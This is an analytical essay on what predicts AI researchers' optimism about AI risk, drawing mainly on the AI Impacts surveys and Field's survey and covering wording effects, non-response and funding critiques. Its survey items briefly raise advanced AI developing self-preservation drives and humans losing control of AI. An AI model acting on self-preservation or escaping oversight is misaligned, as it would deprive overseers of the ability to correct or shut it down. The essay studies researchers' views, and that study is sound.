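# What predicts optimism among AI researchers: expertise, distance from deployment or incentives

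## The three explanations and how each could be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether more advanced AI will turn out well for humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists with nearly opposite estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the chance is effectively zero. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates between these from other well-known figures: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, another neural-network pioneer; about 20% from Elon Musk; and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general AI models).

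Differences in training do not obviously account for this. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio all hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing (Fortune, 2023). Yet Bengio has warned that companies racing for dominance may bring human extinction closer, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. LeCun considers extinction by AI far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

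People usually explain the disagreement among AI researchers by expertise, distance from deployment or incentives. If expertise explains it, better-informed researchers are judging the technology more accurately. If distance does, researchers who work close to products see the technology differently from those who don't. If incentives do, researchers believe what their pay and funding reward. Which explanation is right affects how much weight to give a researcher's opinion, because expertise is a reason to defer to it, while an incentive is a reason to discount it.

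### Three measures of optimism

Any claim about what predicts optimism has to specify how optimism was measured. The simplest measure is an attitude question, which asks for someone's overall feeling or judgment. In a typical example, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American public opinion, asked respondents to rate on a seven-point scale whether the benefits of further AI development outweigh the risks or the other way round. Pollsters put a similar question to 216 computer science professors in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20% of them were "extremely optimistic" about where AI will end up and another 52% "somewhat optimistic". Such questions leave respondents to decide which outcomes count, over what period, and how much an unlikely disaster should weigh against probable gains.

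Another measure is the worry a person names first. When Field asked experts about the top misconception concerning catastrophic risk, one replied that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, similarly told Fortune in 2023 that Hinton was skipping over discrimination and hate language to worry about something farther off. Neither remark includes a probability, and a person who names corporate misuse first might put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 30%. Ratings of concern have a similar weakness. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may worry people because they think it likely or because they think it disastrous, and that the ratings they collected cannot separate the two.

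A stated forecast is a probability or date that a respondent gives for a defined outcome. It is often less exact than it looks. Hinton told CNN that anyone who produces such numbers is "just making a wild guess", and his own have varied. The campaign page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him in 2024 putting the existential threat at more than 50%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". Forecasters also answer different questions. The usual shorthand in interviews is "p(doom)", and Axios observes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Two stated forecasts are comparable only if the outcome, the period and any conditions match.

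The AI Impacts surveys, large polls of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, ask people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity. The hypothetical answer below shows how much the measures can differ for a single respondent.

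| Long-run result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) | 25% |
| On balance good | 35% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 12% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 8% |

This respondent gives good outcomes a total probability of 60% and bad ones 20%. That makes them a net optimist, meaning someone who gives good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones. They also give about a one-in-twelve chance to an extremely bad outcome, the survey's category for results on the scale of human extinction. These answers are consistent with each other and not unusual, since 48% of net optimists in the 2023 survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

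This respondent's answer to an attitude question would depend on values that the five percentages do not contain. If the respondent scores the outcomes in steps of one, from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad, the average is +0.57 and the benefits outweigh the risks. If the respondent keeps the same probabilities but scores an extremely bad outcome at −10, because they consider extinction far worse than an ordinary bad result, the average falls to −0.07 and the risks outweigh the benefits. The average turns negative once an extremely bad outcome counts for a little more than nine times as much as a bad one.

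A respondent who answered 8% would be counted in a headline about researchers who see at least a 5% chance of disaster, but not if the threshold were 10%. The 8% also applies only if high-level machine intelligence arrives. If the respondent gave that a 50% chance and saw no other way for AI to cause extinction, the unconditional figure would be 4%.

### What counts as expertise, distance and incentive

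Expertise takes several forms, and a researcher can have one without the others. Seniority and citation counts measure standing in the field. Subfield needs to be considered separately because machine learning is a collection of specialities. Someone who has spent twenty years on image recognition may know little about how autonomous systems fail. Field quotes Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

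Knowledge of the safety arguments is narrower still. It includes ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that intelligent systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Field measured this knowledge separately from knowledge of machine learning by asking people how well they knew four terms from each literature. Skill at forecasting is another kind of expertise. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting. A superforecaster, a generalist with a record of unusually accurate predictions, may be good at forecasting AI without being an expert in AI research.

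Distance from deployment means how far someone's work is from building and releasing AI products. Surveys usually measure it by type of employer, which is a rough substitute. Evan Hubinger, for example, leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. His employer sells AI, which puts him near deployment, but his work on keeping future systems under control puts him further away. Field let respondents choose between academic researcher, industry engineer or researcher, and safety researcher, whose main work is preventing harm from AI systems, especially loss of control. Hubinger would fit both the industry and safety categories. Distance might also mean access, because company staff can use models that outsiders have not yet seen. Doubt may not rise or fall steadily with distance. In the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", a technology's users and promoters are more certain of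 it than either its makers or outsiders.

Salary and shares are the obvious incentives. According to Axios, shareholders and investors are pressing leading companies to build fast, and stock-market listings are likely to add to that pressure. Grants can have the opposite effect. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the research by Grace and colleagues, and a fellowship in AI safety funded Field's. The effect of reputation depends on the audience, since a prediction that earns respect at a safety workshop may embarrass a researcher at a general machine-learning conference.

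Alarm about AI can also make a company money, or people can suspect that it does. In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many observers saw this as a communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

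### What each explanation predicts

If expertise explains the disagreement, opinion should shift steadily in one direction as knowledge increases. Researchers with equal knowledge should disagree less than the field as a whole, and people who learn more should change their minds. The explanation is weaker if the best-informed researchers are as divided as everyone else, or if different kinds of expertise go with opposite views. The disagreement among the three Turing laureates is already evidence against the version that measures expertise by professional standing, though three people are a small sample.

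*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found specific disagreements in 7,477 of them. Claims about present or past facts made up 39% of the premises in those pairs, but accounted for only 19% of the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved. Forecasts and claims about cause and effect accounted for two-thirds of the root disagreements.

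LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat extinction as unacceptable and mostly agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies is any guide when a failure allows no second chance. Knowing more about today's models would not obviously settle any of these questions, which is evidence against the simplest expertise account, in which one side has not learned the facts. A subtler expertise account is still possible, because knowing a field well could partly mean having better judgement about causes. The podcast guests were also speaking to an audience, so their stated arguments may differ from their private reasons.

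The claim that informed people "see further" means that their forecasts are more accurate. Even a strong correlation between knowledge and concern would show only what informed people think, not whether they are right. Researchers can check short-range forecasts against what happened, but nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result.

The distance explanation predicts that people with the same knowledge and the same money at stake will differ in optimism if they work at different distances from a product. It also predicts that someone's views will change some time after they move from a university to a product team. It would be weakened if academics and industry researchers gave the same answers, or if the gap between them disappeared within a single subfield. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers from industry were less likely to reach pessimistic conclusions. Distance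 would produce that pattern, but so would incentives, because industry researchers are closer to products and also stand to earn more when those products succeed. Separating the two would require unusual cases, such as outside testers who handle unreleased models but own no shares, or retired founders who own shares but no longer build anything.

If incentives explain optimism, researchers with large shareholdings should be more optimistic than salaried colleagues who do the same work, and researchers' views should shift after they sell their shares or their grant runs out. If incentives affect what researchers say more than what they believe, the gap should be wider in signed statements than in anonymous surveys. Mitchell complained that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at Google. Such silence could mean that a researcher had no worries at the time or kept them private, and we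 cannot tell which from public statements alone.

The simplest version of the incentives explanation is that a financial stake in AI makes people more optimistic about it. Amodei and Musk don't fit this version, because both have large financial stakes in AI companies and both give double-digit chances of catastrophe. A defender can reply that warnings also help sell AI products by making them sound powerful. That may be true, but if optimistic and frightened employees both count as confirmation, no answer could ever refute the explanation. To make it testable, its proponents have to state in advance which stake goes with which answer.

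### Why correlations mislead

Almost all the evidence comes from surveys that measure researchers' opinions at one point in time and correlate them with their jobs or backgrounds. Several quite different processes can produce the same correlations.

One of the three explanations is selection, in which people with a given view choose, or are chosen for, a given job, field or survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the AI Impacts paper, write that thinking hard about a subject presumably improves a person's predictions, but that people may think hard about AI risk because they were already worried. A correlation between thinking about AI risk and being concerned about it is therefore weak evidence that the thinking causes the concern.

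Influence runs the other way, when a job, research field or funder changes people's views. An experiment can isolate this effect. Field measured respondents' opinions before and after giving each of them one of four short readings, three of them warnings about powerful technology and one a magazine article on AI that left out existential risk. The readings were assigned at random, so prior worry could not explain a difference between the groups. Field found a slight shift towards concern but no significant effect. However, only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading to the last part of the survey, and a few minutes of reading is much less exposure than years in a laboratory.

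Confounding occurs when a third factor shapes both the job and the opinion. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did. If a company recruited heavily from Asian universities, its staff would tend to expect that milestone sooner than academics elsewhere. In a comparison by employer, this difference would look like an effect of working at the company, even though it existed before the staff were hired.

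Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. The team compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond. These gaps matter because the distance and expertise explanations are about these groups.

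A shortage of industry respondents doesn't bias a comparison between industry and academia if those who answered are typical of their group. But if the industry researchers most confident in their products didn't respond, those who remained would look much like academics, and a real effect of distance from deployment would not appear in the data. Grace and colleagues found few significant links between background and expected outcomes, which is some reassurance about the mix of people in their sample, but we can't infer from this how the nonrespondents in each group would have answered.

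## The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, polled AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, but the group's blog still had no post about them in May 2026. The 2023 round is therefore the latest with published results. Its 2,778 respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think today. It is more useful for studying what predicts their views, because the sample was large and the team compared answers by seniority, employer, place of study and how much respondents had thought about the subject.

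### How the surveys worked

In 2016 and 2022 the team wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues and tried to reach every author. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of these, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
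|---|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Respondents | 355 (outcome question) | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | about 1 in 5 | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

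The invitations gave few details about the surveys' content. In 2016, they referred to progress in the field and a payment, according to Grace (2017) in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. Participants learned only after starting that the survey also included questions about human extinction. The 2023 invitations gave the topic as the future of AI progress. Before the main mailing that year, the team offered $50 to one small group of researchers and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

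The team sent most questions to a random fraction of the sample and often gave different groups different wordings of the same question. Because the team assigned the wordings at random, a large difference between the groups' answers most likely comes from the wording. Everyone received the question about the five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence.

Each respondent gave three combinations of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. To calculate the dates, the team fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, averaged all the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. "A 50% chance by 2047" therefore means that the average curve reaches 50% in 2047, not that half the respondents expected the milestone by then. Respondents were estimating when a task would be feasible, meaning that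 one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to.

### What predicted the expected dates

Grace and colleagues split respondents into four groups by citation count, and again by time in the field, and found no significant differences in when they expected high-level machine intelligence. However, the two comparisons covered only 229 and 208 people, respectively, or about 50 per group. Individual answers ranged over many decades, so the comparisons could have missed a real difference of several years.

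The clearest personal predictor was the region where someone took a first degree. The 11-year gap between respondents who studied in Asia and everyone else is based on 624 people in one group and 985 in the other. In both earlier surveys, those who studied in Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who studied in North America, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke. Expertise, distance from deployment and incentives do not obviously explain the gap. Any of them could play a part if, say, graduates of Asian universities tend to work in different subfields or for different employers, but the published comparisons do not separate these possibilities.

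Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence differed little by publication venue. Researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had published only at the four added venues gave dates about three months apart.

Question wording had a larger effect than any of these characteristics. The team asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's average forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. This 17-year difference is bigger than the regional gap, and it arose between randomly assigned groups with similar expertise, employers and backgrounds.

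Respondents seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. When the team asked 671 of them how much their view on timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

### What predicted good or bad outcomes

A researcher can expect advanced AI soon and still expect it to go well. Across the whole sample, earlier expected dates did not come with more pessimism. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The mean answer to a direct question about extinction barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

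The table below gives the median answers of several groups in 2023. The last column comes from separate questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The medians in a row need not add up to 100%, because each is the middle answer for a single outcome.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Extinction or disempowerment |
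|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Academia | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| First degree in North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Had thought more about the subject | 15% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Had thought less about the subject | 10% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 5% | 5% |

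Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics about good outcomes and no less worried about bad ones. If working close to products or having a financial stake strongly shaped beliefs about catastrophe, the two groups' medians for extremely bad outcomes should differ, and they don't. But the test is crude. People tend to give round numbers, so one group could contain many more alarmed members than the other and still have a median of 5%. "Industry" also includes both data scientists at banks and developers of the most capable models, who differ greatly in their distance from deployment and financial stakes.

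Respondents who studied in Asia looked more optimistic than those who studied in North America on one question and more pessimistic on another. They gave a higher median probability to extremely good outcomes and a lower one to moderately bad outcomes, but their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was twice as high.

The share of participants who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance varied little with citations. It was 58% among all participants, 62% among those with at least 100 citations, 59% among those with at least 1,000 and 56% among those with at least 10,000. The share fell more steadily with time in the current field, from 54% among those with at least five years to 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. If long experience counts as expertise, this decline is slight evidence that expertise goes with less concern. It could equally reflect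 a difference between generations or worried people leaving for other work, and the differences are small enough that Grace and colleagues treat seniority as having little effect.

Women expected less extreme outcomes than men, whether good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the sample, so the difference had little effect on the overall results.

### The conflicting figures on thought and concern

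The team asked everyone how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It compared 1,113 people who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" with 621 who answered "a little" or "very little". In one appendix table, 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less.

These percentages contradict the medians in the table above. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, but the paper gives it as 5%. The results for the whole sample suggest that the 71% is wrong. About 38% of some 2,700 respondents, or roughly 1,030 people, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If the percentages were right, the two groups would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving a few dozen at most among the other 970 or so respondents. Most of those others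 had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought, and it is hard to see why they would be so much less worried than people who had hardly thought about it.

The direct questions about extinction are safer evidence and show a smaller difference, with a median of 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. Those who had thought more also gave extremely good outcomes a higher median probability, 15% against 10%, so they may expect bigger effects of both kinds rather than being more pessimistic overall. All of these figures are subject to the authors' warning that people may think about AI risk because they already worry about it.

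Many respondents believed that knowledge should reduce concern. In 2023, 55% said that people's worries about future risks from AI came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind. A majority of the same sample gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so many researchers who blame misunderstanding for other people's concern must share some of it themselves.

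### Net optimists who see a chance of disaster

In the best-known result of the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents were net optimists, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Both figures come from the question about five outcomes. Net optimists were respondents who gave good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones, so they could still give some probability to an extremely bad outcome.

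The result therefore compares two summaries of one forecast. The two can differ and still be consistent, just as a patient can expect an operation to succeed while putting the risk of dying at 5%. The team never asked these respondents whether they considered themselves optimists, so the result doesn't show how their attitudes relate to their forecasts.

Together, these percentages mean that about a third of all respondents were net optimists who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and slightly more were net optimists who gave it less than that. The remaining 32% were net pessimists or evenly balanced, and nearly four in five of them gave it at least 5%. Net optimism is therefore associated with a lower estimate of extreme risk, but it only weakly predicts any one person's estimate.

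Similarly, 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Across the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The 72% of computer science professors who called themselves optimistic in the 2023 poll and the 68% in the AI Impacts survey are different groups of people, and the two figures measure different things. The poll did not collect probabilities comparable to those in the AI Impacts survey, which did not ask respondents whether they were optimistic. Testing whether self-described optimists give probabilities that match their optimism would require both answers from the same people.

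The closest the AI Impacts survey came to a question about attitudes was asking what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress, so respondents were split over whether to speed up, even though most were net optimists. Opinion may since have moved towards caution. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two results don't measure change, however, because the newer question was about policy rather than feelings.

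### How wording changed the probability of extinction

Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction. Everyone answered the question about five outcomes, and the team also gave each person one of three more direct questions. The figures below combine those in the journal paper with the fuller statistics in Grace and colleagues' preprint.

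| Outcome in the 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run result, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
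| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Respondents gave a lower mean probability to a disaster within 100 years than to a disaster at any time, as they should. But they gave a higher median and mean to extinction because humans cannot control AI than to extinction from AI advances of any kind. The first is one form of the second, so it can't be more likely. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

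The format of the question also seems to affect the answers. The same respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 9% when they divided 100% among five possibilities, but gave means of 14% to 19% when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. Dividing 100% encourages people to leave something for each possibility, which limits how much any one can receive. It is therefore safer to say that most respondents saw a risk of at least 5% than to rely on any particular average.

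The most unstable forecasts in the survey concern automation. High-level machine intelligence is defined in terms of tasks. The team asked a separate group about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in the 2023 forecast, the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 50% in 2047, while the chance of full automation reached 50% in 2116, about 70 years later. The gap was more than 60 years in both earlier surveys.

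Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have imagined employers replacing workers, although both questions said to consider only what was feasible. The questions about individual occupations gave similarly odd results. The average forecast was that machines would be able to replace surgeons and AI researchers only after they could do every human task.

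The gap matters for interpreting the answers about outcomes, because the overall chance of disaster this century depends on whether such machines arrive by 2100. Respondents judged this more likely than not when asked about tasks, but less likely than not when asked about occupations.

### Criticisms and replies

#### Low response

The most common complaint is that only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts replies that this is normal for a large survey of specialists. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but a rate of about 10% could be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

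That shows the survey did well by the standards of its kind, but not that its respondents were typical. About 1,560 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They make up 57.8% of those who answered the question but only about 8% of the researchers the team reached. Any statement about the rest of the field depends on how closely its members resemble the people who replied.

The team checked for some observable differences between respondents and non-respondents. Industry researchers were underrepresented, people with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and women were 66% as likely. Industry researchers and highly cited respondents gave much the same estimates of extreme risk as everyone else, so weighting them proportionately would hardly change the headline figures. Researchers who had studied in Asia responded at 84% of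 the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for their underrepresentation would slightly raise the sample's estimates of that risk.

#### Too many worried respondents

Critics also suspect that people who fear AI were more eager to take part. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers probably were, and mentions a handful of people who wrote in to make sure colleagues interested in safety had been invited. It argues that safety researchers were too few to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and not all of those would be safety researchers.

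People also had little chance to decide whether to take part on the basis of the questions. About 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, and they could have seen at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The invitations included names, affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so recognising the organisers could also have biased who responded. In 2022 the team varied the logos, sometimes using those of organisations known for their concern about AI, and saw no clear effect on response, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

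The best evidence for the defence comes from respondents who had given the subject little thought. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, and people who have barely considered an issue are unlikely to answer a survey because of it. This is good evidence that the result wasn't produced by people already committed to worrying about AI. It is weaker evidence that researchers who had thought about AI risk and dismissed it didn't stay away. In 2024 the team invited non-respondents to give their reasons. Twelve did, and two of them listed among their reasons a wish to prevent effects they expected such research to have. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is.

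Selection can also favour optimists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI experts may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who doubted that AI would achieve much may never have become AI researchers, and a higher response rate would not bring them into the sample. This is optimism about progress, however, and someone who expects rapid progress may still fear its results.

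#### Funders

Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the surveys, is closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival. Critics suspect that the team found what its backers wanted. AI Impacts answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the survey money went to respondents, and Grace argues that it would be strange for a team that wanted biased results to spend $100,000 on reducing bias.

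The reply is convincing about deliberate distortion. The team also registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data and questions, which makes manipulation easier to catch. Funding can still influence which topics researchers study. A funder worried about extinction is more likely than others to pay for a survey with four different questions about it. The answers will then receive more attention than, for example, the finding that 86% of respondents thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

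#### Small probabilities and vague outcomes

Another objection is that people are bad at expressing very small probabilities, and may write 5% when they mean something closer to one in a million. In an experiment, Karger and colleagues showed college graduates the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to estimate the chance of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who were asked an ordinary question.

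AI Impacts replies that someone who thought the risk was tiny and wanted to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which can't all be imprecise ways of writing a tiny number. Both points are reasonable, but none of the four AI Impacts questions asked for odds in the form "1 in X", so nobody knows how much AI researchers' answers would fall if one did.

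In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the question about five outcomes, and their 524 participants gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%, not 5%. That still makes disaster a serious possibility, but it shows that a different team could get a noticeably lower number from the same kind of researcher.

AI Impacts also lists uncertainty about what respondents had in mind among the survey's real weaknesses. "Extremely bad" need not mean extinction, and even the questions that mentioned extinction directly included permanent and severe disempowerment. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often express more concern about issues other than extinction. A headline saying that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction is therefore more specific than the questions they answered.

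### The forecasts for mathematics

Some of the survey's 39 shorter-range milestones can be checked now, unlike its forecasts about long-run outcomes. Two of them concerned research mathematics. One was for AI to routinely and autonomously come up with theorems and prove them, at a standard good enough for top journals. The other was for AI to be given a list of long-standing unsolved problems and solve one without further human input. The list could include the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone within 22 years, or by about 2045, and the second within 27 years, or by about 2050.

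AI was doing mathematics at this level by late 2026. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a version that a computer can check, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The same month it released hundreds of other AI-generated results, as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff note in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem.

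It is debatable whether AI has fully met these milestones, because the survey required AI to work alone and people may have helped choose the problems or guide the work. A 50% date also leaves some chance that a milestone will be reached much earlier. Still, researchers who gave these answers in 2023 expected to wait two decades for abilities that largely arrived in three years.

Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the typical 50% date for AI proving publishable theorems was almost exactly as many years away in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, as in 2022, even though expected dates for high-level machine intelligence had moved much closer. Over the seven years of progress since 2016, researchers had mostly become more cautious about specific tasks. Of the 18 tasks also included in the 2016 survey, 15 had later predicted dates in 2023.

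Expertise in AI thus did not prevent a large error about AI. It is unknown whether the most senior researchers came closer, because only about 250 people estimated each milestone and the published comparisons by seniority do not cover individual tasks. The difficulty persisted after 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

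The 2023 respondents also got the order of two milestones wrong. Their average forecast was that machines would do every human task better and more cheaply by 2047, three years before they solved a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. AI has already solved such a problem, but it can't yet do many ordinary physical jobs.

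## Whether knowing the safety arguments goes with more concern

The AI Impacts team asked researchers how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines but, unlike Field, did not ask what they knew of the arguments that such machines would be dangerous. The answers Field received are the main evidence for the claim, often made by people who worry about AI, that their calmer colleagues have never encountered those arguments.

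### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts and a group of safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which paid for the survey. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship.

Field's familiarity questions ran from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The four terms from AI safety were:

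- the AI alignment problem, or how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors
- instrumental convergence, the claim about shared intermediate goals such as self-preservation
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

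Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The table gives the average answers to six of the statements. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

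| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
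| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. But they were less inclined than academics to say that we can always turn AI off, or that AGI is too distant to matter. They also rejected the complaint about safety work more firmly than any other group, including the safety researchers. The industry averages are all exact multiples of 1/14, so they probably come from 14 people, and chance could easily produce any of the gaps between industry staff and academics.

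The safety researchers do differ from the others on several statements. They agree less that the risks are overstated, by about 1.7 points, which is too large a difference to put down to chance even in a tiny group. They are also much more likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI. The disagreement about AGI is about the technology, and someone could know every term in the safety literature and still agree with the academics.

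### Whether ignorance explains calm

Field found that respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With a sample this size, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4.

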